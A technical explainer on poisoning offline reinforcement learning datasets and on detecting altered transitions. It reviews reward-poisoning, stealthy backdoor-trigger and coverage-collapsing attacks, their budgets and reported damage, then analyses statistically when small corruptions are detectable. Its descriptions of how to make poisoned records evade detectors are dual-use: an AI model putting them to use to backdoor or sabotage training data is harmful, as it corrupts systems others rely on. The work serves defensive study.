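# Detecting adversarial transitions in offline reinforcement learning data

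## What is an adversarial transition, and what would it mean to detect one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Usually the agent learns by trying actions and observing the results. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn entirely from a fixed log of past interactions recorded by some other controller. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, defines the problem this way. This approach suits robots, cars and hospitals, where an untrained agent's experiments would be expensive or dangerous. But anyone who can change the log can change how the agent behaves, and the agent gathers no new experience that could correct a false record. Whether anyone could find the false records by examining the log depends a good deal on what counts as a change and what counts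 as finding one.

### One logged step

Take an invented walking robot whose state consists of two numbers, the height of its torso in metres and its forward speed in metres per second. One line of its log might read:

s = (1.20, 2.00), a = 0.40, r = 2.1, s′ = (1.19, 2.10)

The robot was in state s, applied action a (40% of full motor torque), earned reward r (here, its new speed) and ended in state s′. This four-part record is called a transition. Real robots' logs have the same four fields, with more numbers in each. The transitions of one run, from the start to a fall or a time limit, form a trajectory.

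*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a different origin for each field of a transition. The action comes from the behaviour policy, the controller driving the robot at the time. The next state comes from the dynamics, which for a robot is physics. A scoring rule supplies the reward, and the starting state depends on the behaviour policy's earlier actions. Detecting a forged action, which the controller did not choose, therefore takes different knowledge from detecting a forged next state, which the physics did not produce. The learner often does not know the behaviour policy.

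Most offline methods learn a value function Q(s, a): the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, with a discount factor γ, a little below 1, shrinking each later reward. The Bellman equation ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

Here π(s′) is the action the policy picks in the next state, and E is an average over the next states that might follow. For the best possible policy, the highest value available in s′ takes the place of Q(s′, π(s′)). On any single logged step the two sides will disagree somewhat, and the gap is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

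δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′. Suppose the current estimate is 200 for the logged action and also 200 for the best action in s′. With γ = 0.99, the TD error is 2.1 + 198 − 200 = 0.1. Training reduces the average square of this quantity over the log, which is the loss that Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, take as their starting point. If someone now rewrites the reward as 12.1, the error jumps to 10.1 and training pushes the value of that action up. The values of earlier steps that lead into s depend on it, so they rise too.

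A large TD error may indicate a forged record, but a genuine transition with a lucky outcome can also have one, because the Bellman equation holds only on average. The Q used to compute the error is learned from the same log, which may contain forged records.

### The learners and the benchmark data

The maximum in the TD error causes problems even in data nobody has tampered with, because it uses the values of actions that nobody logged. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one of the agents had collected that data. The agent that hadn't collected it did much worse in every trial. Its value estimates for unfamiliar actions had become inaccurate, and it had no new experience to correct them.

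Four algorithms often attacked in poisoning experiments deal with this in different ways. BCQ, from Fujimoto and colleagues, uses a generative model to suggest actions resembling the logged ones and picks the suggestion with the highest Q-value. CQL, introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), adds a penalty to the Bellman error that pushes down the values of actions the new policy favours and holds up those of logged actions, so that the policy's estimated value errs on the low side. IQL, from Kostrikov and colleagues, never evaluates an unlogged action during training. It estimates roughly how good the best logged actions are, then imitates the log with extra weight on the better actions. Behaviour cloning, the simplest of the four, predicts the logged action from the logged state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview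 of the field, notes that this assumes an expert produced the log.

Behaviour cloning ignores r and s′, so an attacker who changes only those fields does not affect it, whereas the other three learn from both. None of the four was designed to handle forged records. Their safeguards address gaps in the log, and they assume the records are true.

Much of the experimental work uses the benchmark datasets from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). Each task comes with a log for training, typically about a million steps long, and a simulator for scoring the trained controller. To make the "medium" data for the simulated walking and running robots, Fu and colleagues trained a controller online, stopped the training early and then recorded a million steps of its behavior. The "medium-replay" data contain every step the controller took during that training.

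Dataset sizes vary a lot, though. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) lists 1,000,000 transitions (1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps) in the medium dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The medium-replay dataset for the same robot has 202,000, and one kitchen-robot dataset has 3,680. A 1% poisoning rate therefore means 10,000 altered transitions in the first dataset, 2,020 in the second and about 37 in the third.

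### Who can alter a log, and when

An adversarial transition is a logged transition that somebody has altered or inserted to change what the agent learns. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker is a malicious data provider or processor, on the grounds that offline learning encourages people to share experience data openly and developers to train on what they find. A processor could be anyone who merges, cleans or relabels the files before they reach the developer.

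Adversarial transitions can also come from a compromised sensor. If an attacker controls the robot's speedometer, false speeds enter the log as the robot runs. A broken speedometer might produce the same numbers, but the resulting transitions would be corrupt without being adversarial. A detector works only from the numbers, which can't be used to determine motive. However, an attacker, unlike a fault, can choose to corrupt the steps that matter.

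The timing of an attack also affects how far its effects spread. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) separates transition-level poisoning, which happens after collection, from trajectory-level poisoning, which happens during it. If a processor changes the robot's speed from 2.00 to 2.09 in a finished file, only that record changes. If the speedometer reports 2.09 while the robot is running, the behaviour policy may respond with a different torque, and the steps after that are genuine records of a run that would otherwise have gone differently. Liu and colleagues therefore count damage during collection in whole trajectories.

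Counts of changed trajectories and changed transitions are not interchangeable. In HalfCheetah's medium data, changing ten trajectories can alter 10,000 transitions. Papers that count trajectories also differ in how they count a replacement. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a method for certifying how much poisoning a learner can withstand, counts it as two changes, a removal and an addition, while Liu and colleagues count it as one.

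### What a budget permits

Every analysis sets a budget for the attacker, because an attacker without limits could replace the whole log. The most generous budget in common use is ε-contamination, which *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) took from robust statistics. The attacker inspects all N clean transitions, chooses any εN of them and replaces each with an arbitrary tuple (s, a, r, s′), however far from the original. *CS-GBA* (2026), which plants a backdoor (bad behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern is present), also limits the fraction of transitions changed, to 5% or less, but not the size of each change. Its attacker edits only the state, action and reward.

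Other budgets limit the perturbation size, which is how far one transition moves from its true value. Zhou and colleagues require each change to a state to stay below 5% of the largest number in that state, with the same rule for actions. Smaller entries can therefore change by more than 5% of their own value. The largest number in the robot's state is the speed, 2.00, so every entry may move by almost 0.10, which is about 8% of the torso height of 1.20.

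A third kind of budget caps the total perturbation. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bound the sum of the squared sizes of all perturbations, so the attacker can still make large changes to a few transitions. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, bound the cumulative corruption over all episodes and steps, and allow some corruption in every sample.

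For the robot's logged step, in a log of a million, these budgets permit the following. The numbers are illustrative.

| Budget | What the attacker may do to this step | How many steps |
|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination, ε = 1% | Anything, including a reward of minus one million | 10,000 |
| Each change below 5%, as in Zhou and colleagues | Height between 1.10 and 1.30, speed between 1.90 and 2.10, torque between 0.38 and 0.42 | All of them |
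| Sum of squared changes at most 25 | Move it by 5 if every other step stays clean, or by 0.05 if 10,000 steps share the budget equally | Attacker's choice |
| ε = 1% and each change below 5% | The ranges in the second row | 10,000 |

Zhou and colleagues use the combination in the last row for their main result. Comparing budgets across papers takes some care, partly because ε stands for the poisoning rate in some and the perturbation size in others. The comparison also depends on the norm. Qiu and colleagues test pairs of rate and size that run from 1% with size 0.5 to 10% with size 0.05. The product of rate and size is about 0.005 for every pair, but the sum of squares in their own constraint differs between pairs. If each chosen step in a million-step log moves by the full amount, that sum is 2,500 for the first pair and 250 for the last.

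A budget can also limit how much an attacker changes the environment's probabilities, instead of the logged numbers. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) measures the largest relative change in the probability of any next state at each step, and bounds the sum of these changes over the episodes. If the robot would stumble 2% of the time and the attacker raises this to 3%, that step adds 0.5 to the sum. The log shows only whether the robot stumbled, which also happens without an attack.

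This is why a budget does not measure stealth, although attack papers often treat it as if it did. Zhou and colleagues, for example, keep the rate and size low to avoid detection. But a speedometer with noise of up to half a metre per second would hide a shift of 0.05 in the robot's speed, while one accurate to a millimetre per second would reveal it. Detectability varies even more under ε-contamination, where the same budget permits both a reward of minus one million, which anyone glancing at the file would notice, and a tuple that the robot could well have produced itself.

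### Detection as a hypothesis test

In statistical terms, to detect an adversarial transition is to choose between two hypotheses about a record: that it is honest, or that somebody altered it. A typical detector computes a score, such as the TD error or the distance to the nearest similar records, and flags whatever lies above a threshold. The false positive rate F is the share of honest transitions that it flags. Recall, R, is the share of altered transitions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged transitions that really are altered, and it depends on the poisoning rate as well as on the detector:

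precision = εR / (εR + (1 − ε)F)

In a log of a million transitions with 1% poisoned, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate catches 9,000 of the 10,000 poisoned transitions but also flags 49,500 clean ones, so its precision is about 15%. Raising precision to 50% at the same recall would require a false positive rate of about 0.9%. A detector that flags at random has a precision equal to ε, here 1%, so a reported precision means little unless ε is also reported.

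All this concerns transition-level detection, the attempt to say which records are corrupt. Dataset-level detection asks only whether the log contains any corruption, and it can succeed where the other fails. Imagine a weak detector that flags 1% of honest transitions and 5% of altered ones. On a clean log of a million it should raise about 10,000 flags. With 1% poisoned, the expected number is 10,400. If the flags are independent, chance moves the count by only about 100 either way, so an excess of 400 is strong evidence that something is wrong with the log. Yet only 500 of the 10,400 flagged records, under 5%, are altered. An auditor could justifiably reject the dataset and still have no idea which rows to delete. (Neighbouring steps of a trajectory resemble each other, so in practice the count would vary more than this and the evidence would be weaker.)

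That argument needed one fact from outside the log, the 1% false positive rate. An auditor can measure this rate on reference data, meaning data known to be clean. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes De-Pois, a detector from the wider machine-learning literature, as identifying poisoned points with the help of a mimic model trained on clean samples. The reference data must also have been collected in a similar way to the suspect log. HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay files are both clean, but one records a single half-trained controller and the other records all the stages of its training, so comparing them would show large differences unrelated to tampering.

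Without reference data, the auditor has to estimate what is normal from the suspect log itself, assuming that most of its records are genuine. The threshold usually has to come from the log too. If the auditor flags the 1% of records with the highest scores, a million-step log yields 10,000 flags whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

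## How are corrupted transitions made to look ordinary, and why do so few do damage?

An auditor who has only the suspect log can look for rewards of an impossible size, sensor readings outside their usual range, and readings that don't belong together. Attack designers know this, so each published poisoning attack preserves some checkable property of the log and disturbs another. Whether anyone could find the altered records depends on which property the attack preserves and which it disturbs.

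### Changing the rewards and nothing else

The simplest way to keep states and actions looking normal is to leave them alone. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, asked how little an attacker would have to change the logged rewards to make a learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choosing. Their first victim is a learner for a world with a limited number of states and actions. It counts how often each next state follows each action, averages the rewards logged for each state–action pair, and computes the best policy for the world that these estimates describe. The attacker knows the procedure and solves this problem:

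minimise ‖r − r⁰‖, subject to

R(s, a) = average of the altered rewards logged for (s, a)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′))

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + m, for every state s and every action a other than π†(s)

Here r⁰ lists the honest rewards, r the altered ones, π† is the target policy, P is the estimated chance of each next state, and m is a small margin. The first constraint reproduces the learner's averaging, the second is the Bellman equation under the target policy, and the third gives the target action the highest value in every state. All the constraints are linear and the objective is convex, so standard software can find the smallest change to the rewards that satisfies them. Ma and colleagues prove that a solution exists for any target policy, so an attacker who can edit only rewards can make this learner adopt any policy.

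The edits can be large relative to the original rewards. The smallest experiment has two states. Staying put earns a reward of 1, moving to the other state earns 0, and the log has one record of each action in each state. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9. The smallest attack that makes moving better by a margin of 1 swaps the two rewards in both states. Its size, the square root of the sum of squared changes, is 2, while the original rewards measured the same way come to about 1.4.

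The other three experiments look much better for the attacker. Diverting an agent to a different route through a small maze took a reward change with an overall size of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. In a second maze, the change was 0.38, compared with 11.09. The last victim was a controller for a simulated vehicle, learned from 400 logged steps. A change of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, made the vehicle stop near a point one unit away from its intended destination. That is a typical change of about 0.04 per step, to rewards whose typical size is about 5.6.

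The cost depends mainly on how bad the target policy is. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative in any state, margin included. Then

½(1 − γ)Δ√n ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ)Δ√T

where T is the number of records and n the number for the least-logged state–action pair. For the two-state world Δ is 2, and the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. They are loose, but an attacker can compute them from the clean log before deciding whether to bother.

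A small total change can still include a conspicuous one. In the first maze, one reward at the goal cell rose by 2.139, which accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of squares. Uncorrupted rewards in that cell are always 0, so anyone who knew the rules of the maze would notice.

When the log contains many records of the same state–action pair, an attacker can change the pair's average reward by altering all of its rewards slightly or a few of them a lot. Ma and colleagues show that the smallest effective attacks always include one that shifts every reward of a given pair by the same amount. The rewards for that pair then vary among themselves exactly as they did before, and no record stands out from the others. Suppose a pair has 100 records and the attacker needs to raise their average reward by 0.1. The attacker can add 0.1 to every reward or make a sparse attack by adding 10 to just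 one. The total absolute change is 10 either way, so an attacker who only limits that total can choose the sparse attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse attacks are harder to detect, but in this example only the sparse attack produces an absurd reward.

Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume an attacker who, unlike this one, doesn't know the learning algorithm and targets neural networks instead of tables of averages. Their attacker trains some good policies and a bad one on the log, then lowers the reward where the logged action resembles a good policy's choice and raises it where the action resembles the bad policy's.

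To keep the attack stealthy, Xu and colleagues limit both the change to any single reward and the sum of all changes, but both limits are loose. A single reward may change by up to twice the largest reward in the log, and the changes may add up to as much as it would take to flip the sign of 30% of all rewards. If the largest reward in the walking robot's log were 5, the attacker could replace the robot's reward of 2.1 with anything from −7.9 to 12.1.

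Even so, the damage was often modest. Across six combinations of dataset and algorithm, with five runs of each, the attack lowered the summed scores from 488 to 331, while flipping the signs of a random 30% of rewards lowered them to 414. The attack's advantage over random flipping was largest against IQL on Walker2d's medium-replay data, where it lowered the score from 80.2 to 31.9 and random flipping lowered it only to 78.7. CQL's score on Hopper's medium-replay data fell further under the attack, from 85.2 to 30.3, but random flipping lowered it slightly more, to 25.1.

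Corrupting rewards alone sometimes does little damage. On Walker2d's medium data, CQL scored 81.8 with the clean log, 73.1 under attack, and 67.7 when every reward had the wrong sign. Offline algorithms favour actions that the log contains, and this log records a single, fairly competent controller, so it has few examples of bad walking for false rewards to promote. Xu and colleagues point out that the learner can always observe how a competent controller behaved in a fixed log, whatever the attacker does to the rewards.

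### Keeping each number in its usual range

A backdoor attack has to edit states as well, because the trigger is a pattern in the state. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses triggers meant to be inconspicuous. For three simulated robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their medians in the clean log. For a simulated car with a camera, it is a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of a 48 by 48 image. Each altered record pairs the trigger with a reward at the 75th percentile of the log and a harmful action copied from an agent trained to earn as little as possible. The attack avoids the very highest rewards because many of those would look suspicious. It replaces 10% of the records, chosen at random.

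On the walking robot, with its single speed reading, such a record might be

s = (1.20, 1.80), a = −0.70, r = 2.4, s′ = (1.19, 2.10)

with 1.80 as the median speed and 2.4 as the 75th percentile of rewards. A check of each column against its usual range would pass it. But the reward in this log is supposed to equal the new speed, and 2.4 is not 2.10. Nor is it likely that a strong backward torque would have sped the robot up.

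Another weakness of the design is that 100,000 records in a million-step log would carry exactly the same three velocities. Readings from a continuous simulator almost never repeat to the last digit, so counting repeated values would expose these records unless the attacker varied the values slightly.

Gong and colleagues trained agents with nine algorithms on each of four poisoned logs and ran each agent for 100 test trajectories. Without the trigger, the agents performed 3.4% worse on average than agents trained on clean data. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, performance fell by 63.2% on Hopper, 53.9% on HalfCheetah, 64.7% on Walker2d and 47.4% on the driving task. These are averages over the nine algorithms, one of which had hardly learned the tasks. Twenty steps is 2% of a full run for the robots but about 10% of a typical drive. Scattering the same 20 steps through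 a robot's run reduced performance by only 28.3%, 12.9% and 14.9%, apparently because a robot can recover more easily from one bad action than from twenty in a row.

### Ordinary readings in an unusual combination

*CS-GBA* takes the same idea further with half the budget, 5% of the records. It selects one state feature for its strong correlation with others. Its trigger sets that feature to its 95th percentile and leaves the correlated features unchanged.

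Suppose the walking robot crouches as it speeds up, so that height and speed are strongly correlated, and the 95th percentile of height is 1.30 metres. A triggered record might then show a height of 1.30 at a speed of 2.00. The robot reaches both values, but never together. A detector that examines one feature at a time would not flag either value, while one that models height and speed jointly would place the record in a nearly empty region. The attack also changes the logged action only slightly, so the harmful action stays close to behaviour in the log.

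The trigger in *CS-GBA* keeps each feature within its range but does not preserve its distribution, although the paper describes that distribution as strictly maintained. If the altered records are typical in height, the share of records at or above 1.30 rises from 5% to 9.75%, and 5% of the whole log has exactly the same height, which would appear as a spike in a histogram. It is also unclear which reward the attack uses, because the paper's text pairs each harmful action with the maximum reward, while its pseudocode uses the 75th percentile. Using the maximum would put 50,000 records of a million-step log at the top of the reward range, which Gong and colleagues had tried to avoid.

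Using the median, the most ordinary value, as a trigger can harm the agent's normal performance. *CS-GBA* tested both triggers on CQL, and the Hopper agent's return in normal operation dropped to 978 with the median trigger, against 1941 with the 95th-percentile trigger. The paper's explanation is that median readings are so common that the agent mistakes normal states for triggered ones and misbehaves. Gong and colleagues had seen an average loss of only 9.6% on Hopper, but with a different dataset. If the explanation is right, a backdoor's trigger can't be perfectly ordinary, because the learner has to distinguish triggered states from normal ones. Whatever difference it uses is also in the log, where a detector could find it.

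This also helps explain why corrupting 5% or 10% of the records can be enough. The corrupted records are a small share of the log but contain nearly all of its information about triggered states. The log may have no uncorrupted records of what to do when a tall robot is moving fast, and so nothing to offset the false ones.

### Rare sequences and the coverage argument

An attacker can look for such thinly documented regions in the honest data instead of creating new ones. Zhou and colleagues base their attack on this, and support it with an argument about coverage. Let d(s, a) be how often the learned policy would visit a state–action pair and μ(s, a) how often the pair appears in the log. The concentrability coefficient C is the largest value of d/μ over all the pairs in the log. If the policy would spend 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the log, C is at least 10. A known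 result bounds the average gap between the values of the best policy and the learned one:

average gap ≤ 2 R_max C e / (1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest possible reward and e is the error that the learner makes on data distributed like the log. A small fitting error can thus turn into a large value error in places that the policy visits often and the log covers thinly. Zhou and colleagues extend the argument to sequences of l steps. The ratio for a sequence is a product of l single-step ratios, so they bound it by C to the power l. With C = 2 and five steps, the bound grows by a factor of 32 instead of 2.

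That is an upper bound on the error, so the actual error need not grow when the bound does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the steps as independent. Their derivation also treats C, which limits how over-represented a state–action pair can be, as a limit on how much likelier the policy is to choose an action in a given state, but the first limit does not imply the second. The coefficient also leaves out sequences that never occur in the log, so a pattern that the attacker erases completely drops out of the formula instead of raising its value. The intuition is still sound enough, because if a log contains only a handful of recoveries from a stumble, spoiling them leaves the learner with no good example of how to recover.

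The attack sorts state–action pairs into a few groups of similar behaviour, eight in the Walker2d tests, and describes each five-step stretch by the groups it passes through. It then alters the states and actions in the rarest patterns, each within the 5% size bound, until they resemble the most common pattern the bound allows. This makes unusual records look more like the rest, whereas most anomaly detectors look for records that are far from the others.

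Changing 1% of the records reportedly cut the average return over four algorithms and four tasks by 83%, or by 90% when the attacker grouped the records using features from a trained network instead of the raw numbers. CQL's return on Walker2d fell from 3132 to 438. An attacker with access to only 1% of the log still cut that return by 70%. Raising the size bound from 5% to 25% lowered the return only a little further, from 438 to 299.

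Behaviour cloning has no value function, so neither of the bounds above applies to it, yet its return on Hopper fell from 3450 to 384 with 99% of its examples untouched. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage matters to every algorithm. They may be right, but they used one random seed per simulator and averaged over 50 test trajectories, so their figures don't show how much the return varies between training runs. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the theory. Deleting the rare sequences did less damage than disguising them as common ones, but if lost coverage were the only cause, deletion should have done about as much. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the disguised records also distort what the agent learns about common behaviour.

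The changes are also not always small, because the 5% is measured against the largest number in each state. If a joint is turning at 10 radians per second, a torso height of 1.20 metres may change by almost 0.5 metres, or about 40%.

### Large TD errors and the influence argument

A different account of leverage starts from the TD error, δ. Qiu and colleagues borrow a tool from robust statistics, the influence function, which estimates how far a model's parameters would move if one training record counted for slightly more. For a record z and parameters θ it is

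influence(z) ≈ −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L is the loss on that record and H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters. In value learning L = ½δ². If the predicted value of the next state is held fixed, as it usually is in training, then

∇L = −δ ∇Q(s, a)

so the size of the influence grows with |δ| times the size of ∇Q. Qiu and colleagues drop H because it is too expensive to compute for a neural network, assume that ∇Q varies smoothly, and are left with |δ| as the measure of a record's importance.

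The argument holds only to first order, for small changes near a fully trained network. It also concerns the effect of reweighting a record, whereas the attacker alters what the record contains. If two records have similar gradients and TD errors of 0.1 and 5, giving the second a little more weight moves the parameters about fifty times as far as giving the first the same extra weight. But if the attacker adds 1 to the reward of each, δ rises by 1 and −δ∇Q changes by −∇Q in both cases, whatever δ was before. The effect of changing the state can depend on δ, because that change also alters ∇Q. The formula is therefore good at identifying the records whose presence matters most, but less good at identifying those most worth altering, which have to be found by experiment.

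*CS-GBA* compared choosing records at random with choosing those with the largest TD errors, using CQL as the victim and altering 5% of the records. With the trigger on every tenth step, the return on Walker2d was 2972 with random selection and 452 with TD-error selection. On Hopper the returns were 1031 and 33. These gaps are large, but the size of the gap depends on when the trigger appears. On Walker2d, the returns were 3290 and 3166 with the trigger on every twentieth step, and 1803 and 1791 with 20 triggered steps in a row. *CS-GBA* reports a single figure for each setting, with no measure of spread.

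Qiu and colleagues also vary the size of each change. Their attacker has a fixed budget for the sum of squared sizes and maximises the sum of |δ| times size over all records by making each change proportional to |δ|. With a budget of 10 and two records whose TD errors are 3 and 1, the changes are 3 and 1, since their squares add up to 9 + 1 = 10. In principle the attacker changes every record with a nonzero TD error, though most only slightly.

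The tests compare this scheme with three others. One adds random noise to random records. Another picks records at random and pushes each in the direction that raises its TD error fastest. The third pushes the records with the largest TD errors. The same size limit applies to all the changes. The table gives some of the returns for CQL on Walker2d, averaged over five random seeds. An agent trained on clean data scored 3718.

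| Records altered | Size of each change | Sum of squares in a million-step log | Random noise | Random records, chosen direction | Largest TD errors, same limit | Size proportional to TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2,500 | 3152 | 2129 | 929 | 681 |
| 1.5% | 0.33 | 1,630 | 3325 | 2658 | 859 | 924 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 1,250 | 3084 | 2331 | 1417 | 795 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 500 | 3619 | 3528 | 2626 | 2188 |
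| 10% | 0.05 | 250 | 3595 | 3412 | 2987 | 2693 |

The first two columns are an interpretation of the number pairs, such as (0.01, 0.5), that Qiu and colleagues use to label each setting but never define. The natural reading is poisoning rate and perturbation size, and the two numbers have the same product in every setting, which fits this reading. Perturbation sizes differ between records in the last scheme, so the size listed there can only be a typical one.

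On that reading, random noise does little damage at any setting, and changing records in a chosen direction does more. Choosing which records to change by their TD error adds a lot of damage when the changes are few and large, but much less when they are many and small. The proportional scheme usually does the most damage, but the second row contradicts Qiu and colleagues' claim that it does so in every configuration.

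IQL was harder to damage. At worst, its return fell from 1779 to 1197. In three of the seven settings, attacking the records with IQL's largest TD errors did less harm than attacking random records under the same limit, which would not be expected from the influence argument. Much of the evidence for choosing records by TD error also comes from one group, since this report and *CS-GBA* share three authors. Both are technical reports that have not been peer reviewed.

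### Few large changes or many small ones

The last column shows that the fall in return shrinks from 82% to 28% as the attacker spreads the changes over more records. In these settings, a few large changes do more damage than many small ones when the rate times the size of the changes is held equal. The sum of squares is not equal, however, and is ten times as large in the first row as in the last. To match the first row's sum of squares, the changes to 10% of the records would have to be about 0.16 each instead of 0.05, and none of the settings tests that.

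Xu and colleagues found a mild effect in the opposite direction. They kept the total absolute change to the rewards fixed and lowered the limit on any single change from twice the largest reward to 1.5 times, and then to the largest reward itself. This let the attacker alter more records, and the attack became slightly more damaging on the two datasets they tried. The two results are compatible if making a change larger stops adding damage beyond some point. A reward that is wrong by the size of the largest reward in the log may mislead the learner about as much as one that is wrong by twice that.

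Below that point, the attacker would face a trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection. If sizes are in the units of the raw state, moving the robot's torso height by 0.5 metres, as in the first row, would put it at 1.70 or 0.70, and a range check would probably catch either. Moving it by 0.05 would give 1.25 or 1.15, which the robot may well reach on its own, but at that size CQL kept 72% of its return even with a tenth of the log altered.

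## When is a small, sparse corruption statistically detectable?

Suppose first that the auditor knows the exact distribution of uncorrupted records. Few auditors do, but the assumption sets an upper limit on what can be detected, because a corruption that is undetectable with full knowledge of that distribution is also undetectable with less.

### The best test of a single record

An honest record x has probability density p₀(x), and an altered one has density p₁(x). By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, a test that flags a record when the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) exceeds a threshold has the highest recall possible for its false positive rate.

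Even the best test does badly if the two distributions overlap heavily. Total variation distance measures how far they fail to overlap:

TV = max over all sets A of | p₁(A) − p₀(A) |

where p₁(A) is the chance that an altered record falls in the set A. Every detector amounts to a set A of records that it would flag, so its recall R is p₁(A) and its false positive rate F is p₀(A). Whatever the detector computes,

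R − F ≤ TV

In a variant of the walking robot example, the reward is a reading of the robot's speed with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. The auditor knows the expected reward for every state and action. The attacker adds 0.05, a tenth of a standard deviation, to the rewards of 1% of a million records. The likelihood ratio rises with the reward, so the best test flags the rewards that exceed their expected values by the most. TV is 0.04 for this shift, so recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most four percentage points.

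At a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the expected reward. The test flags 612 of the 10,000 altered records (6.1%) and 49,500 unaltered ones, so its precision is 1.2%, compared with 1% for flagging at random. A stricter threshold hardly helps. The most extreme reward in a log of this size is typically a little under five standard deviations above its expected value, where the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, so even that record has only about a 1.6% probability of being altered. A reward would have to be 46 standard deviations above its expected value to be as likely altered as not.

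### Adding up a million records

An auditor who only needs to know whether the log contains poison can pool this weak evidence across records. A record in a poisoned log has density (1 − ε)p₀ + εp₁, and dividing this by p₀ gives the record's likelihood ratio. If the records are independent, the best test adds the logarithms of these ratios and compares the sum with a threshold. When the shift is as small as this one, the sum depends almost entirely on the average reward, so the auditor can check whether that average is higher than expected for a clean log.

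The poison raises the average by ε times the shift, or 0.001 standard deviations. Chance moves the average of N records by about 1/√N, which is also 0.001. Hence

signal = ε × shift × √N = 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1 standard error

At a false positive rate of 5%, this test detects the poison about 26% of the time. If the attacker alters 5% of the records instead, the signal is five standard errors and the test almost always detects the poison. However, recall on individual records stays at 6.1%, and precision rises only to about 6%.

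The signal grows with the square root of N, so a 1% attack would reach five standard errors only in a log of 25 million records. Halving the poisoning rate quadruples the number of records needed.

Another measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average over honest data of the log-likelihood ratio of honest to poisoned. Unlike total variation, it adds up over independent records. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, use a standard result that ties it to a test's errors. If α is the chance of a false alarm and w is the test's power, the chance that it detects real poison, then

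α log(α/w) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − w)) ≤ KL(honest ‖ poisoned)

In the example, each record contributes about ½(ε × shift)² to the divergence, so a million records contribute 0.5 in total. With α at 5%, the bound allows a power of up to 50%, about twice what the best test achieves. A small divergence therefore guarantees that detection is hard, but the bound can overstate the achievable power.

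The calculation so far also assumes that the attacker pushes every reward in the same direction. The reward attack by Xu and colleagues pushes rewards up for bad actions and down for good ones. If half of the altered rewards rise by a tenth of a standard deviation and half fall by as much, the average doesn't change. The variance of the rewards increases, but at a 1% poisoning rate the increase is only 0.07 of the variance estimate's standard error. An auditor who guessed correctly which actions the attacker wanted to promote could reverse the sign of the rewards for the other actions and recover the full signal.

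Concentrating the attack in one place makes it easier to detect. Suppose the attack raises all 10,000 altered rewards, and they all belong to one region of the state space with 20,000 records. The average reward in that region rises by 0.05 standard deviations, or seven standard errors. An auditor who divided the log into 50 such regions and tested each would almost certainly notice the shift.

### When the clean distribution comes from a sample

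If the auditor has to estimate the expected reward from M clean reference records, both averages vary by chance, and the standard error of the comparison grows from √(1/N) to √(1/N + 1/M). The table gives the power of the test for a suspect log of a million records, again at a 5% false positive rate.

| Clean reference records | Signal at ε = 1% (standard errors) | Power | Signal at ε = 5% (standard errors) | Power |
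|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward known exactly | 1.0 | 26% | 5.0 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7 | 17% | 3.5 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 9% | 1.5 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 6% | 0.5 | 13% |

A larger suspect log can't make up for a small reference set, because the signal never exceeds ε × shift × √M. The figures are also optimistic, since they assume the auditor has a single average to estimate, whereas real rewards depend on the state and action. The two sets also have to match very closely. If the meter on the reference robot reads 0.0005 lower, the two averages will differ by as much as they would under the 1% attack.

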